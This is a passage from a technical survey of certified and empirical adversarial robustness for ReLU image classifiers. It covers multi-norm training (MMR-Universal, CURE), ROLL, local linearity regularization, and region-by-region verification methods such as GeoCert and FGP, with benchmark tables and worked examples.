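The second subscript on each distance gives its norm. Each norm has its own weight λ_p and a single target γ_p for both kinds of boundary. Croce and Hein lowered k_B from 20% to 5% of the hidden neurons during training. They found that the best targets were usually one to two times the test radii. For MNIST, they used weights of 3 for the 1-norm and 12 for the infinity norm. Both sets of distances come from the same matrices V, so the second norm adds little computation.

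They trained the small CNN from the single-norm experiments and tested it against all three balls at once. An image counts as certified only if a verifier proves it safe in the 1-norm, the 2-norm and the infinity norm. They chose the radii so that the hull's 2-norm radius is slightly larger than the one they tested:

| Dataset | 1-norm | Infinity norm | 2-norm tested | 2-norm radius of the hull |
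|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.316 |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 4/255 | 0.2 | 0.217 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 2/255 | 0.1 | 0.125 |

Each cell below gives the error on unperturbed images, then the lower and upper bounds on robust test error for the union, in percent:

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 / 88.5 / 100 | 9.32 / 100 / 100 | 6.77 / 71.5 / 100 | 23.29 / 88.6 / 100 |
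| Adversarial, all three norms | 0.80 / 4.9 / 100 | 14.13 / 29.6 / 100 | 8.80 / 45.2 / 100 | 35.41 / 57.1 / 100 |
| Wong and Kolter, 2-norm | 1.11 / 10.3 / 100 | 13.08 / 66.7 / 86.8 | 14.35 / 57.6 / 100 | 40.24 / 54.0 / 100 |
| MMR, 2-norm | 2.57 / 78.6 / 99.9 | 12.85 / 95.8 / 100 | 14.21 / 62.6 / 80.9 | 40.93 / 72.9 / 98.0 |
| MMR-Universal | 3.04 / 12.4 / 20.8 | 18.57 / 43.5 / 52.9 | 15.98 / 51.6 / 52.4 | 46.96 / 63.8 / 64.6 |

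MMR-Universal is the only method with a useful upper bound on every dataset. The ten other training methods that Croce and Hein tested gave only three upper bounds below 98%, and the lowest was 80.9%. On traffic signs, the upper bound for MMR-Universal is below the lower bound for every other method except adversarial training in all three norms, so it is certainly more robust than those methods.

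MMR-Universal misclassifies 46.96% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images, twice as many as an ordinarily trained network. On every dataset, attacks also succeed more often against it than against the network trained adversarially in all three norms. As with single-norm MMR, the clear gain is in provable robustness.

Most of the gap between the bounds on MNIST comes from the 1-norm, where the bounds are 6.4% and 20.8%. In the infinity norm, both are 12.4%. For the other two norms, Croce and Hein had only Wong and Kolter's looser relaxation, because the preprocessing that makes the mixed-integer solver fast does not help there.

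These verifiers checked each ball separately, without requiring it to lie in one region, so the hull formula does not extend their results to other norms. For example, the hull of the two MNIST balls contains a 3-norm ball of radius 0.215, but the three certified balls together contain one of radius only about 0.12.

### The hull as a rule of thumb

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, write that MMR-Universal works only for small networks and relatively small radii. They use the same geometric argument without proving robustness. For CIFAR-10 they used radii of 12 in the 1-norm and 8/255 in the infinity norm, six and four times the earlier ones. The convex hull of the two balls then contains a 2-norm ball of radius 0.618, while their union contains one of radius at most 0.219. The hull's radius exceeds 0.5, a common test radius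 in the 2-norm, which suggests that training against the 1-norm and infinity norm is enough to cover the 2-norm as well.

They therefore attacked each training batch in either the 1-norm or the infinity norm, never the 2-norm. A ResNet-18 trained this way classified 66.4% of test images correctly under 2-norm attacks. Two methods that also train on 2-norm attacks, and need two to three times as much computation, reached 66.0% and 65.9%. These two methods did slightly better on the union of the three norms, at 44.0% and 43.9% compared with 42.4%.

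A further experiment varied both radii but kept their product fixed. The hull's 2-norm radius then stays almost the same, while the union's more than triples from one end of the range to the other. Measured robustness in the 2-norm hardly changed, which is consistent with the hull's radius. The region theorem cannot explain this result, because balls of this size cross many region boundaries. A likelier explanation is that adversarially trained networks stay close to their linear approximation up to about the training radius, a behaviour Roth and colleagues observed.

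Later methods without certificates have improved accuracy further. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) reports up to 53.3% accuracy on the union for CIFAR-10, compared with 51.2% for Croce and Hein's best network. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reaches 39.65% on ImageNet-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes. Robustness in one norm is still a poor guide to robustness in others. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, and found that their worst result over several norms was on average 23.5 percentage points below their infinity-norm result.

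### Certificates for several norms without regions

Certified training still usually targets one norm. For example, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) focuses on the infinity norm and points to other architectures and methods for the 2-norm. Methods that certify several norms no longer use linear regions.

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and predicts the most frequent class. The more often that class wins, the larger the radius it can certify. Gaussian noise suits the 2-norm and uniform noise suits the 1-norm. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (Nandi, Addepalli et al., 2023) uses both, with a separate vote for each type of noise. If the two votes agree, the classifier keeps the larger certified radius in each norm. If only one vote is conclusive, it uses that one, and if the votes conflict,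 it abstains.

On CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer network, adding the uniform vote raised the average certified 1-norm radius from 0.742 to 0.783. The 2-norm average stayed at 0.742, and accuracy on unperturbed images was 60.26%. These averages are not comparable with a certified error at fixed radii, and the guarantees are probabilistic. Smoothing is also poorly suited to the infinity norm. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves that when the input dimension d is large, no method based only on the predicted classes of noisy inputs can give useful infinity-norm certificates for radii beyond the order of 1/√d.

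The closest successor to MMR-Universal is CURE, a set of training methods that Jiang, Cheung and Singh introduced in *Towards Universal Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024). They call it the first framework for multi-norm certified training and do not cite MMR-Universal, which is five years older. CURE trains with interval bounds on small boxes of inputs and gives deterministic guarantees. In the journal version, *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2026), they add that CURE generalizes better to geometric changes and altered image patches unseen in training.

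| Dataset and training | Radii in the 1-norm, 2-norm and infinity norm | Certified error on the union |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MMR-Universal | 1, 0.3, 0.1 | 20.8% |
| MNIST, CURE | 1, 0.5, 0.1 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10, MMR-Universal | 2, 0.1, 2/255 | 64.6% |
| CIFAR-10, CURE | 0.5, 0.25, 2/255 | 38.8% |

On MNIST, CURE performs much better than MMR-Universal. Its certified error is lower than MMR-Universal's 3.04% error on unperturbed images, even though the perturbation balls used for CURE contain all of those used for MMR-Universal. CURE's 2-norm radius of 0.5 is also larger than the 0.316 that the hull guarantees for an affine classifier. Some of the improvement may come from the network and the verifier.

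On CIFAR-10, CURE's 1-norm radius is only a quarter of MMR-Universal's. At CURE's radii, MMR-Universal would certainly do worse than CURE, since its error is already 46.96% without any perturbation. How CURE would do at a 1-norm radius of 2 is unknown.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a network trained only for the infinity norm. At the three MNIST radii used for CURE, its certified error on the union was 5.1%, compared with 100% for every network that Croce and Hein had trained for that norm alone. Certified training in one norm can therefore give strong guarantees in the others, at least on MNIST, although the methods available in 2019 did not achieve this.

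## Training for stable gradients

Large linear regions are useful for explaining a classifier's decisions as well as for certifying robustness. Researchers often explain a decision by the gradient of the classifier's score, for example with a map of the pixels to which the score is most sensitive. If the gradient is completely different a tiny distance away, the map explains little. While Croce and colleagues were developing MMR to resist attacks, Lee and colleagues developed a penalty called ROLL (robust local linearity), which enlarges the regions to make gradients stable.

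A gradient can be stable but still large enough that a small input change flips the prediction, as in a fragile linear classifier, and it can be unstable without the predicted class ever changing. For example, a gap that zigzags between 1 and 1.001 with slopes of 1 and −1 never reaches a tie, but its gradient reverses after every step of 0.001. ROLL's penalty therefore uses only the distances to the region boundaries, not the labels or the decision distance.

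### From region distance to a smooth penalty

Let z_j be the input of hidden neuron j at x, and ∇z_j its gradient. The most direct way to enlarge the region distance in the 2-norm is to minimize, summed over the training points,

L(x) − λ min over j of |z_j| / ‖∇z_j‖₂,

where L is the classification loss and λ sets the weight of the distance. This objective is hard to optimize. At each training point, only the nearest neuron provides a training signal, and the ratio grows without limit as a gradient shrinks to zero. Lee and colleagues replace it with something smoother in four steps:

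1. Fix the scale of each neuron. Let m_j be the smallest |z_j| over the training points, and assume it is positive. Divide the neuron's incoming weights and bias by m_j and multiply its outgoing weights by m_j. The network still computes the same function and every ratio stays the same, but now |z_j| ≥ 1 at every training point. One can therefore add this constraint to the problem without losing the best solution.
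2. Replace |z_j| in the numerator by 1. Under the constraint, 1/‖∇z_j‖₂ is never larger than the true distance, so the optimizer now raises a lower bound on the distance.
3. Remove the reciprocal and the hard constraint. The smallest 1/‖∇z_j‖₂ is large exactly when the largest ‖∇z_j‖₂² is small, so minimize that instead. A term C max(0, 1 − |z_j|) takes the place of the constraint. The penalty is now the largest value over all neurons of ‖∇z_j‖₂² + C max(0, 1 − |z_j|).
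4. Average over many neurons. Instead of the largest value alone, take the mean of the largest few percent, or of all of them. The best MNIST networks used all neurons.

The third step preserves the direction of the original objective but not its value, so the final penalty no longer bounds the region distance.

The result resembles a support vector machine, a linear classifier w·x + b with a wide margin around its decision boundary. The support vector machine minimizes ‖w‖₂² plus C times the sum of max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)) over the data, where each label y is 1 or −1. A point for which y(w·x + b) is at least 1 adds nothing to the sum and lies at least 1/‖w‖₂ from the boundary, so a small w gives a wide margin. ROLL replaces y(w·x + b) with |z_j|. It treats each neuron as a classifier without labels, whose boundary should be far from every data point, on either side. Semi-supervised learning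 uses the same loss for unlabelled examples. The analogy is exact only for neurons in the first layer, because a deeper neuron's gradient differs between regions.

A neuron that is always on or always off can easily keep the penalty low. Training with ROLL alone would therefore favour a network that is a single affine function over all the data, and only the classification loss keeps neurons switching on and off across inputs.

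Unlike MMR, ROLL depends on how a neuron is scaled. At (1, 0.5) in the four-region network, the second neuron has input −0.5 and a gradient of length 1, so its term is 1 + 0.5C. If we double its incoming weight and bias and halve its outgoing weight, the function and the point's distance of 0.5 from the neuron's hyperplane stay the same, but the term becomes 4. Training can adjust the scale to minimize the term. For a single training point at distance d from the hyperplane, the term's smallest value is C − C²d²/4 if C ≤ 2/d², and 1/d² otherwise. Both expressions fall as d grows, so the penalty favors larger distances. With many training points this is only approximate, since a neuron must use the same scale for all of them.

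### Computing all the gradients with forward passes

The penalty requires the gradient of every hidden neuron at every training image. Back-propagation computes one neuron's gradient at a time, and Lee and colleagues' MNIST network has 1,200 hidden neurons. The matrix recursion for V computes the gradients for a whole layer at once, but it requires each layer as an explicit matrix, which is inefficient for convolutions.

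Lee and colleagues instead run an ordinary forward pass to find the activation pattern at x, then freeze it. In the frozen network, each ReLU multiplies its input by a fixed 1 or 0, so every neuron's input is an affine function of the network's input everywhere. They feed this network the zero vector and the vector with a 1 in coordinate k and zeros elsewhere. Subtracting the first result from the second gives the partial derivative of every neuron's input with respect to coordinate k. For D coordinates, a batch of D + 1 inputs gives all the gradients.

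At (1, 1.5) in the four-region network, both neurons are on and the frozen score gap is 6 − x₁ − 4x₂. Its values at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 6, 5 and 2. Subtracting the first value from the other two gives the correct gradient, (−1, −4). These three inputs lie outside the region that contains (1, 1.5), so the original network gives 2, 1 and 2 instead, and the same subtraction would give the wrong gradient, (−1, 0).

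Even this method needs too much memory for photographs, because a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 coordinates. But when the penalty averages over all neurons, its gradient part is a sum of squared partial derivatives over all coordinates. One can estimate this sum by computing the derivatives for a few randomly chosen coordinates and scaling up the result, which is correct on average. The relaxation makes this simple estimate possible, since the original ratio |z_j|/‖∇z_j‖₂ is not a sum over coordinates.

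Lee and colleagues timed one training step of the MNIST network:

| Training | Time per step |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.29 ms |
| ROLL, back-propagation | 312 ms |
| ROLL, forward passes | 26.7 ms |
| ROLL, forward passes with 3 of 784 coordinates | 2.98 ms |

The sampled version takes 2.3 times as long as ordinary training, and Lee and colleagues report that its accuracy and region distances are comparable to the full penalty's. The forward-pass method is about 12 times faster than back-propagation. They calculate a much larger theoretical gain, 8 operations instead of 6,000, but they count multiplying an entire batch as one operation, regardless of its size.

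### Region distances after training with ROLL

For MNIST, Lee and colleagues chose the settings with the largest median region distance on validation images, first at the accuracy of the ordinary network and then at one percentage point less. These are the 2-norm region distances on the 10,000 test images, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1:

| Training | Accuracy | 25% of images at or below | Median | 75% at or below | Largest | Regions containing test images |
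|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0013 | 0.0091 | 10,000 |
| ROLL, C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0037 | 0.0092 | 0.0182 | 0.1070 | 9,986 |
| ROLL, C = 1 | 97% | 0.0125 | 0.0297 | 0.0604 | 0.4345 | 8,523 |

The median grew about 15-fold with no loss of accuracy, and about 50-fold with a loss of one percentage point. In the network with 98% accuracy, test images that shared a region always had the same label. In the other network, some regions contained similar-looking digits from different classes, such as ones and sevens, so a single affine function had to separate them.

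These distances are still small compared with the radii used in robustness tests. The larger median is about a tenth of the usual 2-norm radius of 0.3, and three quarters of the images have a region distance of at most a fifth of that radius. Region distances are never larger in the infinity norm, because the 1-norm of a gradient is never less than its 2-norm. The median in the infinity norm is therefore at most 0.0297, while common test radii on MNIST are 0.1 and 0.3. A region certificate would cover very few test images at any of these radii.

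The gain is more useful for explanations. After training with ROLL, the gradient at the median distance provably stays the same when a single pixel changes by up to two grey levels in the more accurate network and up to seven in the other. The ordinary network's median distance is too small to guarantee this for a change of even one grey level.

MMR seems to enlarge regions more. Croce and colleagues trained a one-layer MNIST network with it, and the average region distance was at least 0.22. The comparison is rough because the two networks have different numbers of layers and a few large values can raise an average well above the median.

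On the recordings of Japanese vowels, ROLL raised the recurrent network's median region distance from 0.00006 to 0.0002 at equal accuracy, and to 0.0012 with accuracy one percentage point lower. Lee and colleagues had no validation data for this task and chose the settings using the test set, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

### A network too large to certify

Lee and colleagues took an 18-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes, using 360 random coordinates to estimate the penalty. They replaced its max-pooling with average-pooling, which adds no region boundaries. Calculating exact region distances in 268,203 dimensions required too much computation, so they measured how much the gradient changes in the neighbourhood of an image.

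Gradient distortion is the 1-norm of the change in the gradient of the correct class's score when an image is perturbed. It was measured on 1,024 test images, with perturbations of infinity norm up to 8/256. For each image, the distortion was averaged over 8,000 random perturbations, and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and recombines the best candidates, searched for its largest value. A gradient-based search cannot work here because the gradient is constant within each linear region and jumps at the boundaries.

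| Measure over the test images | Ordinary | ROLL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.7% | 80.8% |
| Median of the average distortion | 777.4 | 732.0 |
| Median of the largest distortion found | 1,118.2 | 1,046.7 |
| Highest distortion found for any image | 5,473.5 | 3,882.8 |

The medians fell by only about 6%, although the worst case improved by 29%. Part of the improvement may come from smaller gradients, because ROLL penalizes the size of every hidden neuron's gradient. If all gradients shrink by 6%, the differences between them also shrink by 6%, even if their directions are as unstable as before.

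The perturbations that most distorted the gradient changed the predicted class of 40 images in the ROLL network and 42 in the ordinary one. Because the search looked for changes in the gradient rather than misclassifications, these counts are weak evidence about robustness to attacks.

### Penalizing departures from linearity

Small regions need not be a problem if the gradient barely changes from one to the next. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, accordingly penalize the loss's departure from its linear approximation, wherever the region boundaries lie. For a radius ε, their measure is

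E(x) = max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − ∇L(x)·δ|.

Adding and subtracting the linear term splits the change in the loss into two parts:

L(x + δ) − L(x) = ∇L(x)·δ + [L(x + δ) − L(x) − ∇L(x)·δ].

The expression in brackets is at most E(x), and by Hölder's inequality the linear term is at most ε‖∇L(x)‖_q. The loss anywhere in the ball is therefore at most

L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖_q + E(x).

The first two terms are the objective of the first-order gradient penalty, and E(x) covers everything the first-order expansion omits. At x = (1, 0.5) in the four-region network, with the logistic loss and a radius of 0.7 in the infinity norm, the loss is 0.313 and the gradient term is 0.188. The linear approximation has its largest error at (1.7, 1.2), across the line x₂ = 1, which gives E(x) = 0.473. A penalty on E(x) therefore responds to the steep region that a gradient penalty at the data point misses.

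Qin and colleagues call their penalty the local linearity regularizer (LLR). It adds λE(x) and μ|∇L(x)·δ*| to the loss, where δ* is the perturbation at which the linear approximation is least accurate. They approximate δ* with a few steps of PGD.

The second term turns out to be partly redundant, because cross-entropy is curved even where the network is affine. At (1.5, 0.2) with ε = 0.4, this curvature alone makes E(x) 0.019. With two classes, E(x) can be zero inside a region only if the score gap is constant on the ball. A small E(x) therefore tends to force a small gradient too. Qin and colleagues derive the inequality

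|∇L(x)·δ| ≤ √(2(E(x) + e)/p_c),

where p_c is the predicted probability of the correct class. The error e comes from a quadratic model of the loss, which treats the network as linear but keeps the curvature of cross-entropy. In experiments the second term still helped. Without it, accuracy under attack fell from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet.

### Why LLR gives no certificate

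The bound on the loss could in principle prove robustness. If the cross-entropy is below log 2, about 0.693, the correct class has a probability above one half, so no other class can have a higher score. An input is therefore robust if

L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖_q + E(x) < log 2.

But E(x) is a maximum over the whole ball, and a search by gradient steps can only give a lower bound on it. At (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.7, the three terms add up to 0.974, so the condition correctly fails. A gradient search that starts below the line x₂ = 1 stays there, just as PGD does, and finds an error of at most 0.053. Using that value gives a sum of only 0.554, which would certify an input that the network misclassifies after a permitted perturbation. A proof would require an upper bound on E(x), which means bounding how a nonlinear network behaves over the whole ball.

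Qin and colleagues used softplus, log(1 + e^t), in place of ReLU because their method requires a smooth loss, so their networks also have no linear regions to search. A softplus network has some gradient almost everywhere, which makes the search less likely to stall, though it may still miss the maximum.

### Results in 2019

Qin and colleagues started from the observation that when they trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacks with one or two PGD steps, E(x) was around 10 and a strong attack reduced accuracy to zero. With four or more steps, E(x) was around 0.1 and accuracy under attack was about 46%. Training on short attacks had made the loss surface so irregular that a few gradient steps no longer found adversarial examples, which is a form of gradient masking.

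Penalizing E(x) directly needed fewer steps. Training with the linearity term alone and two PGD steps gave 44.5% accuracy under the strong attack, compared with zero for two-step adversarial training. With a single step, accuracy was only 1.6%.

The main CIFAR-10 comparison used a radius of 8/255 in the infinity norm and a residual network 40 layers deep. An untargeted attack pursues whichever wrong class currently has the highest score, while a multi-targeted attack tries each wrong class separately. These are the accuracies for the versions with softplus:

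| Training | No attack | Untargeted attack | Multi-targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| Curvature penalty | 84.45% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

(TRADES penalizes the difference between the predictions for original and attacked images. The curvature penalty, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed in 2018, is an earlier attempt to flatten the loss surface.)

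LLR ranked first only under the stronger attack. Adversarial training lost more than five percentage points of accuracy from the weaker attack to the stronger one, while LLR lost about two. This fits the idea that even a weak attack is close to the worst case when the loss is nearly linear.

On ImageNet at a radius of 4/255, LLR reached 47.0% accuracy under the untargeted attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. Accuracy on unperturbed images was 72.7% for LLR and 69.2% for adversarial training. LLR needed two PGD steps per update instead of 30, and training on the same 128 processors took 7 hours instead of 36. At a radius of 16/255, however, accuracy under attack was 6.1% for LLR and 6.3% for adversarial training, and LLR's accuracy on unperturbed images was almost 13 percentage points lower. These ImageNet tests used only 1,000 images, and the multi-targeted attack required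 too much computation to run on them.

### Stronger attacks and later rankings

The CIFAR-10 result held up unusually well under later testing. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack and tested it on 49 published models without randomized components. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases. The exception was the LLR network, whose accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% in Qin and colleagues' own evaluation. That evaluation used many random restarts and required far more computation than AutoAttack.

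Other penalties intended to make a network locally smooth did worse. In the same tests, accuracy fell from 41.4% to 38.5% for a network trained with the curvature penalty, and from 15.5% to 0.26% for one with a regularized Jacobian. *Manifold Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) is especially relevant because its penalty uses the piecewise linear structure of ReLU networks to keep the outputs and decision boundaries smooth near the data. Its network has 1.35% accuracy under AutoAttack on RobustBench, so a penalty derived from the geometry of linear regions can fail almost completely against a strong attack.

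LLR's robust accuracy is no longer competitive either. In April 2026, LLR ranked 69th on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for the infinity norm, 21 percentage points behind the leading network's 73.71%. That gap can't be attributed to the training method alone, because the leading network is much larger and its adversarial training used 300 million additional synthetic images.

### Linearity and one-step adversarial training

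Local linearity is now most useful for making fast adversarial training work. Training on attacks with a single gradient step is fast, but it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under one-step attacks jumps while accuracy under PGD drops to nearly zero, often within one epoch. In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed preventing this with a penalty that keeps gradients aligned across the perturbation ball. Their network has 43.93% accuracy on RobustBench, close to the 44.04% of an early PGD-trained network with a larger architecture. ELLE, a 2024 method by Rocamora and colleagues, also encourages the loss to be locally linear.

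In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) examined the shape of the loss after such a collapse. They trained a network on one-step attacks of radius 8/255 and then varied the step size at test time. Accuracy was high for a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The network resisted perturbations of about the size used in training, but a much smaller step in the same direction could fool it. A linear loss could not behave this way, because it would change steadily along the step.

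Teymourian and colleagues argue that strong regularization reduces accuracy on unperturbed images and often requires new settings for each dataset. SORA instead measures linearity and adapts the attack to it. Its measure, PertAlign, is the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients before and after the attack step. Training already computes nearly all of both gradients, so PertAlign adds almost no computation. In one run, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under one-step attacks and PGD visibly separated. SORA takes larger steps while the gradients agree and smaller ones when they diverge, and it also randomizes the step for each pixel. They report that SORA consistently prevents the collapse and matches or exceeds the robustness of earlier fast methods, using the same settings for all datasets.

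For a two-class ReLU network, PertAlign is exactly 1 as long as the step stays inside one linear region and the gradient is not zero, because the loss gradient within a region is always a multiple of the same vector, the gradient of the score gap. PertAlign can fall only when the step crosses into a region where that vector has a different direction. PertAlign measures only the direction of the attack, so it is 1 even for the attack from (1, 0.5) with radius 0.7, which misses the adversarial example at (1.7, 1.2).

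## Certifying robustness by searching from region to region

When the nearest region boundary is closer than the predicted decision boundary, the region theorem gives only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. An algorithm can improve this bound by crossing the region boundary, computing the affine function on the other side and continuing from there. If it processes the boundaries in order of their distance from the input, it eventually finds the exact distance.

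### Checking a few neighbouring regions

Croce and colleagues sketch a short version of this search in an appendix to their work on MMR. It maintains a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the distance from x to the nearest tie. At first, l is the region distance d_B, and u is the distance to the decision boundary inside the region of x. As long as l is smaller than u, the search repeats these steps:

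1. Cross the nearest hyperplane that it has not yet crossed, by flipping the state of that neuron in the matrix Σ.
2. Recompute V and a, which give the hyperplanes of the new region.
3. If the new region contains a closer tie, lower u to that distance.
4. Raise l to the distance of the next hyperplane. If u is now smaller than l, u is the exact answer.

In the four-region network, with the score gap g = 2 − ReLU(x₁) − 4 ReLU(x₂ − 1), the search from (1, 0.5) needs to check only one neighbouring region. At that point, the lower bound l is 0.5 and the upper bound u is 1 in the 2-norm. Crossing the line x₂ = 1 switches the second neuron on, and the gap becomes 6 − x₁ − 4x₂. The nearest tie in the new region is at distance 3/√17 ≈ 0.73, so u falls to that value. The next hyperplane, x₁ = 0, is farther away, at distance 1, so u is exact.

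Larger networks need many more crossings, but Croce and colleagues stopped after five regions. For the networks trained with MMR alone, this limited search raised the average certified 2-norm radius by at most 0.11, and adding adversarial training changed the gain little. With one hidden layer, the radius rose from 0.25 to 0.33 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.42 on Fashion-MNIST, while linear relaxation certified 0.70 and 0.66. Five crossings raise the lower bound only slightly when dozens of hyperplanes lie at similar distances, because the bound cannot exceed the distance to the nearest uncrossed hyperplane.

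### GeoCert

Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, removed the limit on the number of regions. Their algorithm, GeoCert, keeps searching until it reaches the nearest tie, and it works for every p-norm with p ≥ 1.

GeoCert relies on the linear regions forming a polyhedral complex, which means that whenever two regions touch, they share an entire side, edge or corner. The bricks in a wall do not form a polyhedral complex, because the long side of a brick touches parts of two bricks in the next row. Jordan and colleagues prove the property for ReLU networks by adding one neuron at a time. Each new neuron cuts some existing regions in two. The neuron's input is continuous across the face shared by two regions, so the cuts on the two sides meet there.

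This property keeps the search manageable. The outer boundary of an arbitrary union of k polytopes in n dimensions can have on the order of k^(n−1) convex pieces. If the polytopes form a polyhedral complex, the boundary has no more pieces than the polytopes have faces. Each face borders at most two regions, so crossing it leads to only one new region. For almost all choices of weights, exactly one neuron switches at the crossing.

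The algorithm stores faces in a priority queue, a list from which it always removes the nearest entry first:

1. In the region that contains x, compute the distance from x to every face, including any piece of the decision boundary, and put the faces in the queue.
2. Remove the nearest face. If it belongs to the decision boundary, stop and return its distance.
3. Otherwise, open the region on the other side if it is new, add its faces to the queue, and go back to step 2.

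The first decision face to leave the queue is the nearest one because the distances of the removed faces never decrease. Suppose GeoCert has just removed a face and opened the region behind it, and let z be the closest point to x on one of the new faces. The straight line from x to z starts in the area explored before this region was opened and must leave that area, at z or earlier, through a face that was already in the queue. That face is no farther from x than z, and neither is the face GeoCert removed, since it was the nearest in the queue. No new face is therefore closer than the removed one. The distance of the last face removed is also always a valid lower bound on the distance to the nearest decision face, so an interrupted run still gives a guarantee.

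From (1, 0.5), the search in the 2-norm takes two steps:

| Region opened | Faces added, with their distances | Nearest face in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0, x₂ < 1 | x₂ = 1 (0.5); x₁ = 0 (1); decision face on x₁ = 2 (1) | x₂ = 1 |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 1 | decision face on 6 − x₁ − 4x₂ = 0 (0.73); x₁ = 0 (1.12) | decision face at 3/√17 |

GeoCert returns 3/√17 after searching two of the four regions. Both regions have a face on the line x₁ = 0. The line is at distance 1 from the input, but the upper region's face starts at (0, 1), which is 1.12 away.

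This difference between a face and its hyperplane accounts for most of the computation. Computing the distance to a hyperplane takes one division, but computing the distance to a face requires finding the nearest point on the hyperplane that also satisfies the region's other inequalities. This is a linear program in the 1-norm and infinity norm and a quadratic program in the 2-norm. In the worst case, GeoCert solves one such program per hidden neuron in every region it opens.

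Jordan and colleagues avoid many of these programs by first running a quick attack. If the attack finds an adversarial example at distance U, GeoCert can ignore any face farther away than U. It can therefore skip every hyperplane that misses the ball of radius U around the input, and every neuron that provably stays active or stays inactive throughout that ball.

GeoCert can also order the queue differently. Let L be an upper bound on how much the score gap g can change per unit of distance. Instead of ranking a face by the smallest distance to any point y on it, GeoCert can rank it by the smallest value of the distance to y plus g(y)/L, using the least favourable class if there are several. This postpones regions where the gap is still large. The answer remains exact because g is zero on the decision boundary.

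### Running times of GeoCert and its successor

Jordan and colleagues compared GeoCert with the mixed-integer solver of Tjeng and colleagues on 128 MNIST images. The networks only had to tell ones from sevens:

| Hidden layers | Norm | Average exact distance | GeoCert | Mixed-integer solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 50 and 10 neurons | infinity | 0.191 | 1.3 s | 0.9 s |
| 20 and 20 neurons | infinity | 0.187 | 4.0 s | 0.7 s |
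| 10, 50 and 10 neurons | 2 | 1.555 | 4.8 s | 4.0 s |
| 20 and 20 neurons | 2 | 1.607 | 21.9 s | 5.8 s |

The solver was faster in all four cases, but GeoCert did better when neither method could finish. With a five-minute limit on a network with three layers of 20 neurons, GeoCert proved 2-norm radii between 1.36 and 2.50 for five random images, while the solver proved 1.0 or 2.0. Part of this advantage comes from the solver's coarse grid, since it tested only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on.

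Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020), in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, made the search faster by working layer by layer. Their algorithm, LayerCert, starts with the large cells formed by the first layer. It processes them in order of distance and subdivides a cell only when it reaches it. They prove that LayerCert never solves more convex programs than GeoCert, and that each program has no more constraints than a matching GeoCert program. LayerCert can also discard a cell and everything inside it if a quick bound shows that the cell contains no tie within the search radius.

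For a network with three layers of 20 neurons, LayerCert with these bounds reduced the average time per image from 212 to 23 seconds and the number of programs from 3,298 to 613. These runs used the infinity norm, a maximum radius of 0.3 and the same task of separating ones from sevens. For three layers of 50 neurons, every version of both algorithms reached the 1,800-second time limit on at least one image.

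### Fast Geometric Projections

*Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) presents FGP, an algorithm that checks robustness within a fixed radius ε of an input x without solving convex programs. In each region, FGP computes the distance from x to the whole hyperplane of every neuron. If a hyperplane is within ε, FGP flips that neuron in the region's activation pattern and adds the new pattern to its queue. These steps are matrix arithmetic, which a graphics processor can do for many regions at once.

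A hyperplane is never farther away than the face it contains, so FGP cannot miss a region that intersects the ball. It may waste time on regions outside the ball, or on patterns that no input produces. If the queue empties before FGP finds a decision hyperplane within ε, the input is robust.

When a decision hyperplane is within ε, FGP moves x to the closest point on it and runs the network there. If the network predicts a different class or a tie, that point is an adversarial example. If the class stays the same, the point lies outside the region where the hyperplane's formula is correct. The decision boundary may still enter the region elsewhere in the ball, so FGP returns "unknown".

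The four-region network gives an example of each case if the second class is correct. At (3, 1.5), the score gap is x₁ + 4x₂ − 6 = 3. The local decision hyperplane is 0.73 away, and its closest point is (2.82, 0.79). That point is not a tie because it lies below the line x₂ = 1, where the gap is x₁ − 2 = 0.82. The nearest tie is the corner at (2, 1), at distance 1.12. The input is therefore robust for ε = 0.8 but not for ε = 1.2, and FGP returns "unknown" for both. At the larger radius, FGP also checks the hyperplane x₁ = 2 from the lower region, but the closest point is (2, 1.5), where the gap is 2. GeoCert would compute the distance to the actual faces and return 1.12.

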